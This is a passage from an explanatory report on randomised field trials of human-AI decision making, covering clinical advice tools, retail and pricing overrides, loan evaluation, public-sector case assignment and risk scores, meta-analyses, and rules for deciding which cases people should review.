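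Bad advice does not explain the lack of a clear benefit. A panel of experts reviewed 1,000 outputs with red warnings and considered 92 percent definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in only 19.5 percent of these cases, partly in 57.3 percent and not at all in 23.2 percent. The panel judged the officer's response unjustified in 72 percent. This time Penda added no incentives for officers to use the tool. Wang and Baiocchi point out that the tool advises the clinician but researchers measure the patient's outcome, so a trial can fail because of how the advice reaches the clinician.

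Ignored advice is only part of the explanation, because the officers' work did improve. In a review of 2,000 visits, experts were more likely to approve of the diagnosis and the treatment plan in the AI group, with odds about 1.7 times as high for each. But about 98 percent of patients in both groups had no treatment failure within two weeks, so there were few failures for better plans to prevent. Many officers in the control group had also probably learned from the tool before the trial, because Penda introduced an earlier version in February 2024 and officers came to use it in about 60 percent of visits.

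The trial was also too small to detect a modest benefit. To detect a fall in treatment failures from 2.0 to 1.5 percent with 80 percent power, researchers would need about 10,800 patients per group, before allowing for patients who share an officer. This trial had about 4,700. To detect a fall in bad outcomes from 20 to 15 percent, they would need only about 900 per group. Effects on health outcomes are therefore easier to detect in patients who are already seriously ill, such as those in GOLDEN BRIDGE II, a cluster trial of decision support for stroke care that the *BMJ* published in 2026.

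Agweyu and colleagues estimate that AI Consult led to between 13 fewer and 1 more treatment failures per 1,000 patients. A clinic might still want the tool, because it cost 4 cents per patient and adjusted spending on antibiotics was 15 cents lower in the AI group. But the promising improvement in notes in the first study was not enough to show that patients would be healthier.

### Advice, staffing and the order of work

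Each of these tools changed more than the information that clinicians received.

| Study | Advice | People reading each case | When the advice appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI | Risk score and marks on the image | One instead of two in about 92 percent of cases | Score before reading, marks after a first look |
| PRAIM | "Normal" tag and alerts | Two in both groups | Tag before reading, alert after an unsuspicious reading |
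| AI Consult | Comments on notes and plans | One in both groups | During the consultation |

MASAI tested AI together with a change in the number of readers, so its results do not show that one reader would be enough without AI, or that AI would help if every image still had two readers. A trial could separate these effects with four groups, combining one or two readers with and without AI.

Researchers could also get part of the answer more cheaply by now running the software on the control group's images and picking out those that score 10. Two radiologists read the images with this score in both groups, so a difference in the number of cancers found would mainly reflect the software's advice. For images that score 1 to 9, the comparison would be between one reader with AI and two without. The software did not analyse the control images during the trial, but Lång and colleagues planned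 to store the trial's mammograms so that researchers could test newer algorithms on them.

The timing of advice also affects what people do with it. In PRAIM, radiologists saw an alert only after they had made their own judgement, and they rejected about half of the alerts they saw. To learn whether they were right, researchers will need to follow the women whose alerts were rejected. If many of these women later develop cancer, the radiologists trusted themselves too much, but if few do, the rejections spared healthy women unnecessary tests.

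At Penda, developers first gave the advice when the officer sent a patient to the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the officer had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. The developers moved the advice to the moment when the officer finishes each part of the notes. This did not help officers who wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine, so Penda had to coach them to write during the visit.

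## Running trials in firms and public agencies

Some firms have compared human-with-AI and AI-alone results directly, because a shop can ignore a random half of its managers' decisions to see what happens. A clinic could hardly do that with its doctors' decisions. The firms' staff were doing their normal jobs, unlike Dell'Acqua's recruiters, who judged applications he had created. Public agencies have less freedom because their decisions affect children, students and people on welfare. Most have varied what staff could see, although an agency in Peru took one decision away from its managers.

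### Ignoring managers' overrides at random

An American retailer of car parts built a tool that flagged slow-selling products for removal from a store's shelves. Its buyers rejected more than half of the suggestions. Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha tested whether the buyers' decisions were better than the tool's. According to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021), the company followed the buyers' overrides in some stores and ignored them in a random selection of others. The trial lasted 12 months and covered more than 30,000 products.

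*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports that merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77 percent. The overrides lowered profitability for mature and declining products but raised it for new products, by more than 23 percent according to George Mason University. Most of the parts were older. If new products had brought in a tenth of the profit, the overrides would have reduced profit on everything else by about 9 percent.

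The researchers attribute this to the algorithm's lack of sales history for new parts. Car dealers do the repairs while a model is under warranty, and they buy parts from the manufacturers, so the manufacturers learn early which parts are selling. Buyers said in interviews that they often hear this from suppliers. The trial did not test the explanation, for example by comparing buyers with and without such contacts. Because the tool proposed only removals, the trial also tested only one kind of override and can't show whether buyers would spot a product that the tool wrongly kept.

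*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two similar experiments at Zalando, a European online fashion retailer. Each week an algorithm sets a discount of 0 to 70 percent for every product in every country. Category managers can override it, but only to lower the price, and they choose the same discount for all countries. The prices they set account for about 15 percent of revenue.

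Zalando didn't randomise customers, because it would then have charged people different prices for the same item. Randomising single products could have biased the results: if the company blocks a discount on one pair of boots, shoppers may buy a similar pair from the control group, which inflates that group's sales. The researchers therefore randomised clusters of similar products within each country.

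The first experiment lasted 15 days and covered 124,923 combinations of product and country. To limit the commercial risk, it included only the half of the overrides whose forecast profit margins compared worst with those at the algorithm's prices. The second lasted 13 days, covered about five million combinations and blocked every override in the treatment group. The table shows the effect of blocking on products whose price a manager had changed.

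| | First experiment: worst-looking overrides | Second experiment: all overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Price | +30% | +14% |
| Units sold | −65% | −39% |
| Revenue | −60% | −38% |
| Profit | +237% | no significant change |

The 237 percent gain is less dramatic than it looks, because average expected profit without blocking was probably close to zero, and even a small gain is a large percentage of a number that small. In the first experiment, expected profit without blocking was negative for half of the products and positive for the other half.

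The flat average in the second experiment combines two groups of overrides. Blocking those with above-median forecasts reduced profit, while blocking the rest seemed to raise it, but not significantly. The firm's own forecast could thus identify good overrides, even though the algorithm could have chosen those prices itself. To explain this, Huelden and colleagues point to the limits Zalando places on the algorithm, such as a maximum price change per week, which managers can break and are sometimes right to.

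The experiments' main weakness is their short duration. Managers often cut prices to clear stock that is selling badly, and a store that sells 39 percent fewer units in two weeks still has those clothes to sell. If Zalando must sell them later at a deeper discount, the experiments understate the value of the overrides.

### Loan evaluators who see the algorithm's reasons

Comparing firms that give staff discretion with firms that don't is a poor substitute for a trial, because the firms also differ in other ways. Costello, Down and Mehta, who ran a randomised experiment with 428 lenders, point out that lenders who rely on personal relationships also choose pay and working habits that suit discretion.

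Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025), in *The Power of Disagreement*, had evaluators and an algorithm assess loan applications together. The experiment varied whether they had limited or rich information, and whether the evaluators saw the algorithm's reasons. Joint decisions were better than those made by either the humans or the AI alone, which meets the strict definition of complementarity.

In Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Lu explains that the algorithm was already very accurate and that the gain came from correcting a few errors. Too much disagreement made decisions worse. Showing evaluators the reasons hardly changed how often they overrode the algorithm, but it made their overrides more accurate. Reviewers A and B in the earlier example differ in the same way.

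Evaluators did best when they overrode an algorithm that contradicted itself, for instance by recommending rejection while listing a steady income and a clean repayment record as the main factors. They can catch errors this way only when the errors produce visible contradictions. A newer system that writes a smooth justification for every recommendation could make as many mistakes but give evaluators less to notice. Explanations alone may also not be enough. Lu's research summary, *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process*, reports that people reduced the default rate, compared with the machine alone, when they had both extensive information and the machine's explanations.

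Lu also says the collaboration reduced wrongful rejections without significantly increasing bad loans. A bank checking this for its own staff will have a selective labels problem unless it lends to some applicants it would normally reject, because it can observe repayment only on loans it makes.

### Replacing managers in Peru

Peru's environmental enforcement agency, OEFA, must finish its cases against polluting firms before legal deadlines. Managers used to decide which legal analyst received which case. In 2023 the agency built an algorithm that assigned cases to analysts based on each case's complexity, deadline and expected working time, and that evened out workloads. *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) analyses an experiment with 95 analysts and 1,405 cases. The algorithm first made a list of cases for every analyst. The agency then erased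 the lists of a randomly chosen control group and asked managers to distribute those cases as they saw fit.

By the end of the year, analysts had finished 44.1 percent of the cases in the control group and 37.8 percent in the algorithm group. The estimated loss from automation is 5.0 percentage points (standard error 2.6) after adjustment for the characteristics of cases and analysts, and 4.3 points (standard error 4.5) without it. The first estimate narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance and the second misses it by a wide margin, so the trial provides only suggestive evidence of a loss.

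The most likely cause is that the algorithm matched cases to analysts less well than managers did. When managers chose, a case on an experienced analyst's list was about 15 percentage points more likely to be complex than a case on another analyst's list, compared with 3 points when the algorithm chose. The algorithm's loss also seems to come mostly from complex cases, though this result too is only marginally significant.

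The experiment compares human-alone with AI-alone assignment. Managers never saw the algorithm's lists for their own analysts, so the results don't show how they would have edited those lists if allowed. The trial may also overstate how well managers usually perform, because it left them with fewer than half of the analysts to handle and so more time to think about each one.

OEFA also printed a suggested completion date beside a random selection of cases. This raised timely completion by about 4 points, mainly for cases that managers had assigned. Part of that gain may come from analysts postponing undated cases to finish dated ones, which would widen the difference between the two groups without increasing the total work completed.

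### Two scores for the same applicant

Showing officials a false score could reveal whether scores sway them, but it would harm real people. Lee and colleagues avoided this in the admissions experiment described earlier because neither of their two models was known to be worse. Officers saw a score from 1 to 10 with no indication of how uncertain it was, so the experiment does not test whether they decide differently when told that a score is uncertain.

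The two scores differed for 14,305 applications. Showing officers the higher score raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.33. The data are compatible with a rise of up to 1.1 points, which would mean a quarter more admissions, because only about 4 percent of these applicants got in when officers saw the lower score.

The treatment was also mild, since the scores were only one or two steps apart in more than 70 percent of the disagreements. About 4,000 applicants had scores that differed by three to six steps. If the higher score was displayed for half of them, the published admission rates imply that about 3.4 percent of those with the higher score were admitted, compared with 2.5 percent of those with the lower. That gap could be chance, and picking out a subgroup after seeing the results is risky. Still, the experiment does not prove that a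 university's officers will neutralise an arbitrary score.

### Child-protection teams with a risk score

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a trial in an American county where teams of about six social workers have a few minutes to decide whether to investigate a family that someone has reported. For a randomly chosen share of families, the team could open a score from 1 to 20 that predicted the child's risk of entering foster care within two years. The trial had a sample of 4,681, and teams consulted the score in at least 73 percent of decisions.

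Hospital admissions for injuries fell by 6 percentage points, or 29 percent, although the teams investigated no more families than before. Differences in harm by race, sex and income halved. Black children with low scores had been more likely to face an investigation than other children with low scores, and this gap closed.

Investigations of high-scoring children did not increase, so the teams were not simply following the score. Their written notes show more attention to the new allegation, to every child in the family and to which adult had custody. Grimon and Mills think the score saved the teams from searching for the family's history by summing it up. The trial had no AI-alone arm, so the researchers estimated the best result the algorithm could have achieved by itself. The teams did at least as well, but that comparison is imprecise.

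The true main effect is probably smaller than the estimated fall of 6 points. Teams sent an investigator to about 30 percent of the reported families. Even if the score had changed every one of those choices, roughly one visit in five would have had to keep a child out of hospital to produce a fall that large. Better notes may also have contributed by helping investigators once they arrived.

A second trial supports the claim that such scores can help. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) studied 4,752 referrals over 14 months in Northampton County. Supervisors who saw a score arranged more foster care and services for the children at highest predicted risk, and later reports of maltreatment fell. The score worked through different decisions than in the first trial, where high-scoring children received no extra attention. Maltreatment reports are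 also a less reliable measure than hospital records, because they depend on someone noticing and reporting the maltreatment, and foster care changes which adults are around the child to do so.

### How a live pilot ended Smart Check

In June 2025, MIT Technology Review, the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw described how Amsterdam had tested and then abandoned Smart Check. The algorithm scored welfare applications and flagged those that staff should investigate for mistakes or fraud. The city hoped to investigate fewer people needlessly and to treat groups equally, so it measured how often the flags were right and whether some groups received more wrong flags than others.

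An early version of Smart Check, tested on past cases, wrongly flagged applicants with a migrant background more often than other applicants. The developers gave some training cases more weight until the gap had largely gone. In 2023 the city ran the model on new applications alongside its caseworkers. Smart Check flagged more people than the caseworkers did and was no better at finding applications that deserved an investigation. It was also biased in a new way, wrongly flagging Dutch citizens and women more often. The city ended the project instead of putting the model into use.

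The earlier tests could not have reliably shown either problem. They used people the city had chosen to investigate in the past, who may differ from the people who apply next month. A correction that balances one set of cases might not balance another. The tests also could not show whether the model improved on caseworkers handling the same new applications. The city needed the live comparison to find that out, and it had to be willing to drop the project if the model did worse.

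### When staff do not follow the assignment

At Zalando, software carried out the assignment, and category managers did not know an experiment was under way. In Peru, people could interfere with the assignment, and after the randomisation OEFA cancelled some lists and moved about 6 percent of the remaining cases to other analysts.

It is tempting to drop everyone who departed from the plan, but they may differ from the rest, and the groups would no longer be comparable. Researchers instead compare people as chance first assigned them, which they call an *intention-to-treat* analysis. If some people ignored their assignment, this understates what the tool does when people use it. A simple correction is

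$$\text{effect of use}=\frac{\text{difference in results between the assigned groups}}{\text{difference in the share who used the tool}}.$$

In the child-protection trial, correcting for 73 percent use changes the estimated fall from 6 points to about 8. This assumes that the score had no effect when a team did not open it, and that teams in the control group never saw it. In Peru, the same correction raises the estimated loss from 5.0 to 5.5 points.

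No such correction can recover missing cases. OEFA's changes reduced the control group from 46 lists to 39, but the algorithm group only from 58 to 56. Assuming each missing list held ten cases, the raw gap between the groups would shrink from 6.3 points to about 2 if analysts would have finished none of them, and grow to about 11 if they would have finished them all. An agency can prevent most of this loss by locking the lists before anyone knows who is in which group, and by following every case to the end even if a manager moves it.

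### Effort, fairness and missing results

Some outcomes depend on how hard the decision-maker works after making the decision. A manager in Peru may remind analysts about the cases she chose for them, and those cases will finish sooner even if the match was no better. A loan officer who approves someone against the algorithm's advice has a reason to chase repayments. Researchers can avoid this problem by using records from people with no stake in the decision, as Grimon and Mills did with hospital records. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advising, suggests randomly assigning advisers to students so that researchers can separate the adviser's influence from the tool's.

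People in the control group may miss out on something useful. Withholding the tool is easiest to defend when nobody yet knows whether it works and the control group gets the usual service. It becomes harder to defend if early results show a clear benefit, so an agency needs a stopping rule, as a hospital does. Sometimes the people exposed to the tool bear the greater risk. An applicant whom Smart Check wrongly flagged, for example, faced an investigation that a caseworker might not have ordered. Zalando, whose risk was purely commercial, managed it by first blocking only the overrides it had least reason to trust. A public agency could likewise start where a mistake does the least damage.

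Finally, a firm rarely has to publish what it finds. A vendor whose tool failed and a company whose managers were found to be losing money both have good reason not to. Selective publication distorts the sizes of published effects as well as their number. With Peru's standard error, an estimate must reach about 5.1 points to be significant at the 5 percent level. If the true loss were 2 points and organisations published only significant losses, every published figure would be more than twice the true loss.

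Public registration helps because it lets outsiders see that a trial took place. The AEA RCT Registry, an online register of economists' experiments, had an entry for Grimon and Mills's trial in August 2020 and had marked it as completed by September 2022. If no paper had followed, other researchers could have asked why. Amsterdam's failure, by contrast, became widely known after the city let journalists examine the model.

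### What the successful overriders knew

The overrides that helped mostly drew on facts the algorithm did not have. The car-parts buyers had news from suppliers, and the social workers had the caller's latest account. Lee and colleagues cite a trial at Georgia State University in which advisers plausibly relied on such knowledge in about two-thirds of their interventions. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in a lender's records, without an experiment. Loan officers added more profit to the AI's recommendations when they had gathered more "soft" information, which is hard to record in a database. They added less when their interests conflicted with the lender's.

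Zalando's managers are a less certain case. They follow fashion closely, but the experiments can't show whether their good overrides were profitable because of this knowledge or simply because they broke the algorithm's price limits. The loan evaluators instead noticed that the tool's output did not fit the case, as did the hotline staff in Allegheny County who resisted faulty scores. A developer could automate part of that check.

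Ferreira and Cermeño León credit Peru's managers with knowledge that is hard to record, such as who writes well under pressure. But the advantage they measured came from matching complex cases with more experienced analysts, and the agency had both complexity and years of experience on file. A revised algorithm could have made the same match, at least for the analysts OEFA had already hired when it drew up the lists. The retailer could likewise ask its buyers to enter what suppliers tell them so that the tool can use it. This would be much harder for a hotline call, where the decisive fact may be something the caller has only just seen.

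## Deciding which cases a person should review

At the car-parts retailer, overrides helped only with new products, so the obvious policy is to ask buyers only about those. Most organisations don't have such a clear division. They have an average result, perhaps from someone else's experiment, and must work out which future cases a person should review.

### The average over 106 experiments

Vaccaro and colleagues screened 5,126 papers and kept the 74 that reported results for people alone, the algorithm alone and the two together. These papers, published from January 2020 to June 2023, covered 106 experiments with 370 comparisons. To put different tasks on one scale, the researchers used *Hedges' g*, which is the difference in average performance divided by the standard deviation, with a small correction for small samples. If participants' accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage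 points, a *g* of −0.23 means a loss of about 2.3 points.

| People with the algorithm, compared with | Average *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of people alone and the algorithm alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, where that was people | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The better of the two, where that was the algorithm | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

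This evidence comes from older systems, mostly built before language models became common. It also comes largely from laboratory tasks that were easy to score, often with participants hired online. Effects varied so much between experiments that the average poorly predicts the effect in any one workplace. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the analysis found no overall effect in either direction when restricted to studies from 2022 and 2023. The comparison is also slightly biased against the combination, because the higher of two noisy averages is more likely to have been raised by chance. Publication bias probably doesn't explain the loss, since journals are more likely to favour studies in which working together helped.

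A more important objection is that in over 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after the algorithm gave its output. Only three experiments assigned some parts of the work to people and others to the algorithm in advance. Their average *g* was 0.22, but the interval runs from −0.42 to 0.87. The analysis therefore shows that giving a person the final decision after the algorithm's output often disappoints, but it leaves open whether dividing the work would do better.

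The same researchers have since repeated the exercise for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). AI agents found the papers, screened them and extracted the numbers, producing 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 comparisons in 54 experiments, because most studies never tested the AI alone, and it shrinks to −0.20 without outliers.

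In the update, experiments that divided the work showed better results. But the researchers tested many such features without correcting for the number of tests, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. The update also does not clearly repeat the older finding that combining people and algorithms improves results where people are the stronger side. Automating the update adds some doubt, because the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage themselves, although an AI model from another company rechecked the figures from 30 papers and found no wrong mean, standard deviation or sample size.

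Average accuracy, even if measured perfectly, is not enough to design a review policy. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, cite a result by Peng and colleagues that complementarity is generally impossible if the rule for combining two answers uses only each side's overall accuracy, so the rule must use information about the case. Campagner and colleagues also examined seven clinical studies and found that a much stronger algorithm can discourage people from correcting it, which they call a "dominance trap". The combination could still succeed despite automation bias if people and the algorithm tended to be wrong about different cases.

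### A rule for one case

Let *p* be the chance that the algorithm is wrong in a particular case. Let *B* be the benefit of correcting a wrong recommendation, *H* the harm of overturning a right one and *k* the cost of a review, all in the same units. With the correction rate *c* and the harmful-override rate *s* defined earlier, a review is worthwhile if

$$p\,c\,B-(1-p)\,s\,H>k.$$

The first term is the expected gain from corrections and the second is the expected loss from harmful overrides. Solving for *p* gives a threshold:

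$$p>\frac{k+sH}{cB+sH}.$$

Suppose a reviewer corrects half of all errors and spoils 4 percent of right answers, *B* and *H* are both 100, and a review costs 2. The threshold is then 6/54, or about 11 percent. For a case with a 5 percent chance of error, review has an expected gain of 2.5, an expected harm of 3.8 and a cost of 2, for a net loss of 3.3. At 20 percent, the net gain is 4.8. If reviews were free, the threshold would still be 7.4 percent, which is the earlier break-even formula applied to a single case.

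| Change to the example | Review if the chance of error exceeds |
|---|---|
| None | 11% |
| Reviewer corrects a quarter of errors instead of half | 21% |
| Reviewer spoils 10 percent of right answers instead of 4 | 20% |
| A review costs 10 instead of 2 | 26% |

The two kinds of recommendation often need different thresholds. Suppose missing a disease costs 1,000 and an unnecessary referral costs 100. When the recommendation is "healthy", a correction prevents a missed disease and a harmful override only causes an unnecessary referral, so review is worthwhile if the probability that the algorithm is wrong is above 1.2 percent. When the recommendation is "disease", a correction only prevents an unnecessary referral and a harmful override misses a disease, so review by the same person is worthwhile only above 47 percent. A clinic that used one threshold for both would send far too many of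 the "disease" cases to review, or far too few of the "healthy" ones.

The rule's weakest assumption is that *c* and *s* are the same for every case. A blurred image that confuses the algorithm may confuse the reviewer too, so the correction rate could be lowest where errors are most common. An organisation should therefore estimate both rates separately for easy and doubtful cases. It should estimate them again after it introduces the policy, because reviewers who see only doubtful cases may start to override the algorithm more freely.

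### Sending the doubtful cases to a person

The simplest way to apply the rule is to send people the cases in which the algorithm is least confident. But the software's reported confidence is not the same as *p*. A model that reports 95 percent confidence may be right only 85 percent of the time, so the organisation has to group past cases by reported confidence and count the errors in each group. Suppose this gives the following result for 1,000 cases, with the same reviewer and costs as before.

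| Actual chance of error | Cases | Errors | Net gain per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 700 | 21 | −4.4 |
| 15% | 200 | 30 | +2.1 |
| 49% | 100 | 49 | +20.5 |

Reviewing all 1,000 cases adds 14 right decisions, worth 1,400, and costs 2,000. Reviewing only the 300 doubtful cases adds about 31 right decisions and costs 600. Fewer reviews produce more right decisions because the reviewer can no longer overturn any of the 679 right answers in the confident group. The Swedish breast-screening trial divided its work similarly, but by risk instead of confidence, keeping a second reader only for the highest-scoring images.

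This policy fails when the algorithm is confident and wrong. The 21 errors in the first group never reach a person. Suppose a fault in the data, like the changed image format in Toronto, raised that group's error rate to 15 percent without lowering the reported confidence. The group would then contain 105 errors, and none would appear in the reviewers' records. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies a system that uses experts' answers to learn a language model's true accuracy at each level of confidence, but it gets those answers only for the cases it sends to them. An organisation that reviews only doubtful cases similarly can't see how often the algorithm is wrong when confident, so it also needs to check some of the confident cases.

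### Training a model to defer

The algorithm's low confidence in a case is a poor reason to send it to a person who is no more likely to get it right. Suppose the algorithm has a 60 percent chance of being right about one scan and an 85 percent chance for another, while a radiologist has a 55 percent chance for the first and a 95 percent chance for the second. A rule that sends her the scan the algorithm is less confident about would choose the first, but she would improve the result only on the second.

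In *learning to defer*, developers train the algorithm to make this comparison. They need past cases that include both the right answer and the decision a person made without help. Training penalises the algorithm for its own errors on the cases it keeps and for the person's errors on the cases it hands over, often with an added penalty for each handover. The algorithm so learns which cases people tend to decide better than it does. Madras and colleagues published one of the first papers on the method in 2018.

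Laboratory evidence for learned deferral rules is easier to find than trials in working organisations. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) tested a learned rule on a standard set of small photographs that people had labelled. The rule reached higher accuracy, with fewer mistakes and consultations along the way, than one that deferred whenever the classifier's confidence fell below 50 percent. However, the learned rule could choose the most suitable of three experts, while the simple rule picked one at random. The researchers had also added noise to the labels, which left the experts right only about 44 percent of the time. A hospital therefore can't infer much about its radiologists from this test.

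Learned deferral can also be wrong with high confidence, since it too relies on patterns in past data. And it goes out of date when the reviewers or their skills change. A model that learned to defer to an experienced radiologist will keep sending cases to her less experienced replacement.

Another limit is that deferral uses only one side's judgement in each case. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) gives an example in which the person and the machine each have a different fact, and either alone is right half the time. A similar case would be an insurance claim that is valid only if the date on a paper receipt matches the date in a database. If a clerk has only the receipt and the algorithm has only the database, neither can do better than guess, so deferring to the clerk doesn't help. But if the clerk types in the date from the receipt, the algorithm can check whether the two match. Asking a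 person for a missing fact may therefore be a better use of their time than asking for a decision.

### Changing or withholding the advice

An organisation that wants a person to decide every case can still choose what advice to show. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, tested this choice in an online hiring game. Each of 1,083 participants decided whether to hire 25 invented applicants. Of two facts about each applicant, participants saw only the job the applicant wanted, and the algorithm used only the applicant's personality type. All engineering applicants were good, compared with 60 percent of sales applicants and 40 percent of communications applicants. Someone who made the best use of either fact alone would have been right 76 percent of the time.

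The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five kinds of advice:

| Advice | Right decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 69.5% |
| *Predictive*: the algorithm's best guess for each personality type | 76.2% |
| *Triage*: the same, but no advice for two of the five types | 78.8% |
| *Complementary*: the best guess for sales and communications applicants only | 81.6% |
| *Complementary triage*: complementary, but no advice for the same two types | 80.1% |

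The predictive and complementary algorithms gave different recommendations only for applicants with personality type E. Most type E applicants were good, but only because the engineers among them were, so the predictive algorithm recommended hiring all of them. The complementary algorithm was designed on the assumption that participants would hire the engineers anyway, and it recommended rejecting type E, which was better advice for the other jobs. Participants did override that recommendation for most engineers. On its own, the complementary algorithm would have been no more accurate than the predictive one, so a developer who tested both without people would have had no reason to choose it.

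The experiment supports changing the advice more clearly than it supports withholding it. Withholding advice for two types raised accuracy by 2.6 points with the predictive algorithm. With the complementary one, accuracy was 1.5 points lower, a difference that could easily be chance. In theory, complementary triage was the best design. A perfectly rational participant would have made one mistake in 25 cases with it, but real participants made about five. McLaughlin and Spiess suspect that the more complicated advice was harder to use.

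This was a favourable test because the designers knew exactly what participants knew and when that knowledge would help. Participants also had a chart of the whole applicant pool beside each decision, and about a third of the people who started the survey were excluded for failing a comprehension check. If a real manager did not realise that all the engineers were good, the complementary algorithm would lead her to reject some of them. An employer has to learn where its managers need help, and McLaughlin and Spiess propose training the algorithm on the mistakes people make without advice. A period of silent deployment can record people's unaided decisions, but selective labels make it hard to tell which were mistakes.

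Staff may also take a lack of advice as approval, even when the designer withheld advice because the algorithm's output was uncertain. The planners of the family-doctor trial worried about this risk.

### Two independent answers and a tiebreaker

In a *hybrid confirmation tree*, a person and the algorithm judge the case without seeing each other's answers. If they agree, that answer stands. If they disagree, a second person decides. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared the tree with ordinary advice in ten existing datasets, on topics including skin cancer, colonoscopy, deepfakes and rearrest predictions. It simulated the tree by pairing people who had judged the same case without advice.

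The tree was more accurate on all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by about 4.5 points overall. The difference came from cases where the first person and the AI disagreed.

| When the first person and the AI disagree | Share of all cases | Final answer right with advice | Final answer right with a tiebreaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI is right | 21% | 34% | 71% |
| The AI is wrong | 13% | 80% | 47% |

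People who had already formed a view mostly kept it, whether or not the AI was right. A second person with no earlier answer confirmed right AI answers twice as often, but also confirmed more wrong ones. In the table, the tree gains 7.8 points over advice in the first row and loses 4.3 in the second. The AI was wrong in 38 percent of disagreements in these datasets. At these rates, the tree would do worse than advice if that share were above about 53 percent.

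The tree can fail badly when the first person and the AI make the same mistake, because nobody else checks the case. The AI was wrong in 23 of every 100 cases, and the first person disagreed in only 13 of those, so the tree accepted a wrong answer at the first step in about one case in ten. The same figures imply that unaided people were right in about 73 percent of the cases the AI got right but only 57 percent of those it got wrong, because some of the same things misled both.

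The tree also needs reasonably skilled people. If *h* is a person's accuracy, *a* is the algorithm's, and all errors are independent, the tree beats the algorithm alone only if

$$\left(\frac{h}{1-h}\right)^2>\frac{a}{1-a}.$$

If an algorithm is right 90 percent of the time, people must be right more than 75 percent of the time. If it is right 98 percent of the time, they must be right more than 87.5 percent of the time. Shared errors raise these thresholds. In a dataset of fake hotel reviews, where people did little better than chance, three kinds of advice with explanations beat the tree.

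In Berger and colleagues' study, the tree required a tiebreaker in 22 to 49 percent of cases, depending on the dataset, so it used more labour than the advice it outperformed. A fairer test would give the advised group a second person for the same share of cases. The tiebreakers also didn't know they were breaking a tie. In a real clinic, a doctor who receives only disputed cases will know that someone disagreed with the AI, and may guess who. A live trial would be needed to show whether the tree is still more accurate under those conditions. If it is, a hospital could use its best people as tiebreakers. When the first person was among the weakest third and the tiebreaker among the strongest, the tree was 17 points more accurate than advice to the first person alone.

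### When there are more cases than reviewers can handle

AI can increase the amount of work that people have to check, as a study of software development shows. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling the number of *pull requests* per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change that a colleague normally checks before it takes effect. By April 2026 the monthly number of pull requests per active developer had risen from 21.2 to 44.3, and about 90 percent involved AI tools.

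| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests, all developers | 1 | 3.1 times as many |
| People who review | 1 | 1.5 times as many |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Judging by the figures, reviewers commented on about 1.7 times as many changes as before, but the number of changes grew faster. The typical reviewer still wrote comments in about three reviews a month and approved about twice as many changes without comment.

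The share of changes that the company reversed did not rise, and He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden fall in quality. Perhaps the missing reviews would have caught little, or the automated reviewers caught the same faults. But the reversal rate includes only faults that somebody noticed and fixed by reversing the change, so the study can't rule out hidden defects or code that is harder to maintain. The researchers' main estimate is that AI raised each developer's output by about half, but developers chose when to start using it, so AI may not have caused the whole increase.

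Evidence from other projects is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations and found that people reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests with no trace of AI. The rate was typically 8 points lower for pull requests with such traces, but the gap disappeared once the researchers weighted the data by contributor, so it may have more to do with which contributors use AI than with how reviewers treat AI-generated code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study in which AI-generated code needed 11.8 percent more rounds of review than human-written code. He et al. found no increase in rounds, but AI-authored changes took about 20 percent longer to get from first review to approval.

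When reviewers can't handle every case above the threshold, the organisation should rank cases by net gain per minute of review and start at the top. In the earlier example, 300 of 1,000 cases were worth reviewing. If staff have time for only 100, reviewing the most doubtful 100 keeps 83 percent of the benefit of reviewing all 300. Taking cases from the 300 as they come would keep a third of it on average.

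Asking staff to work faster may achieve less than it seems to. Suppose working faster halves the correction rate to 25 percent and leaves harmful overrides unchanged. The threshold then rises to 21 percent, so reviewing the 200 cases with a 15 percent chance of error does more harm than good. The organisation would do better to stop reviewing those cases and have staff spend the time on the other 100.

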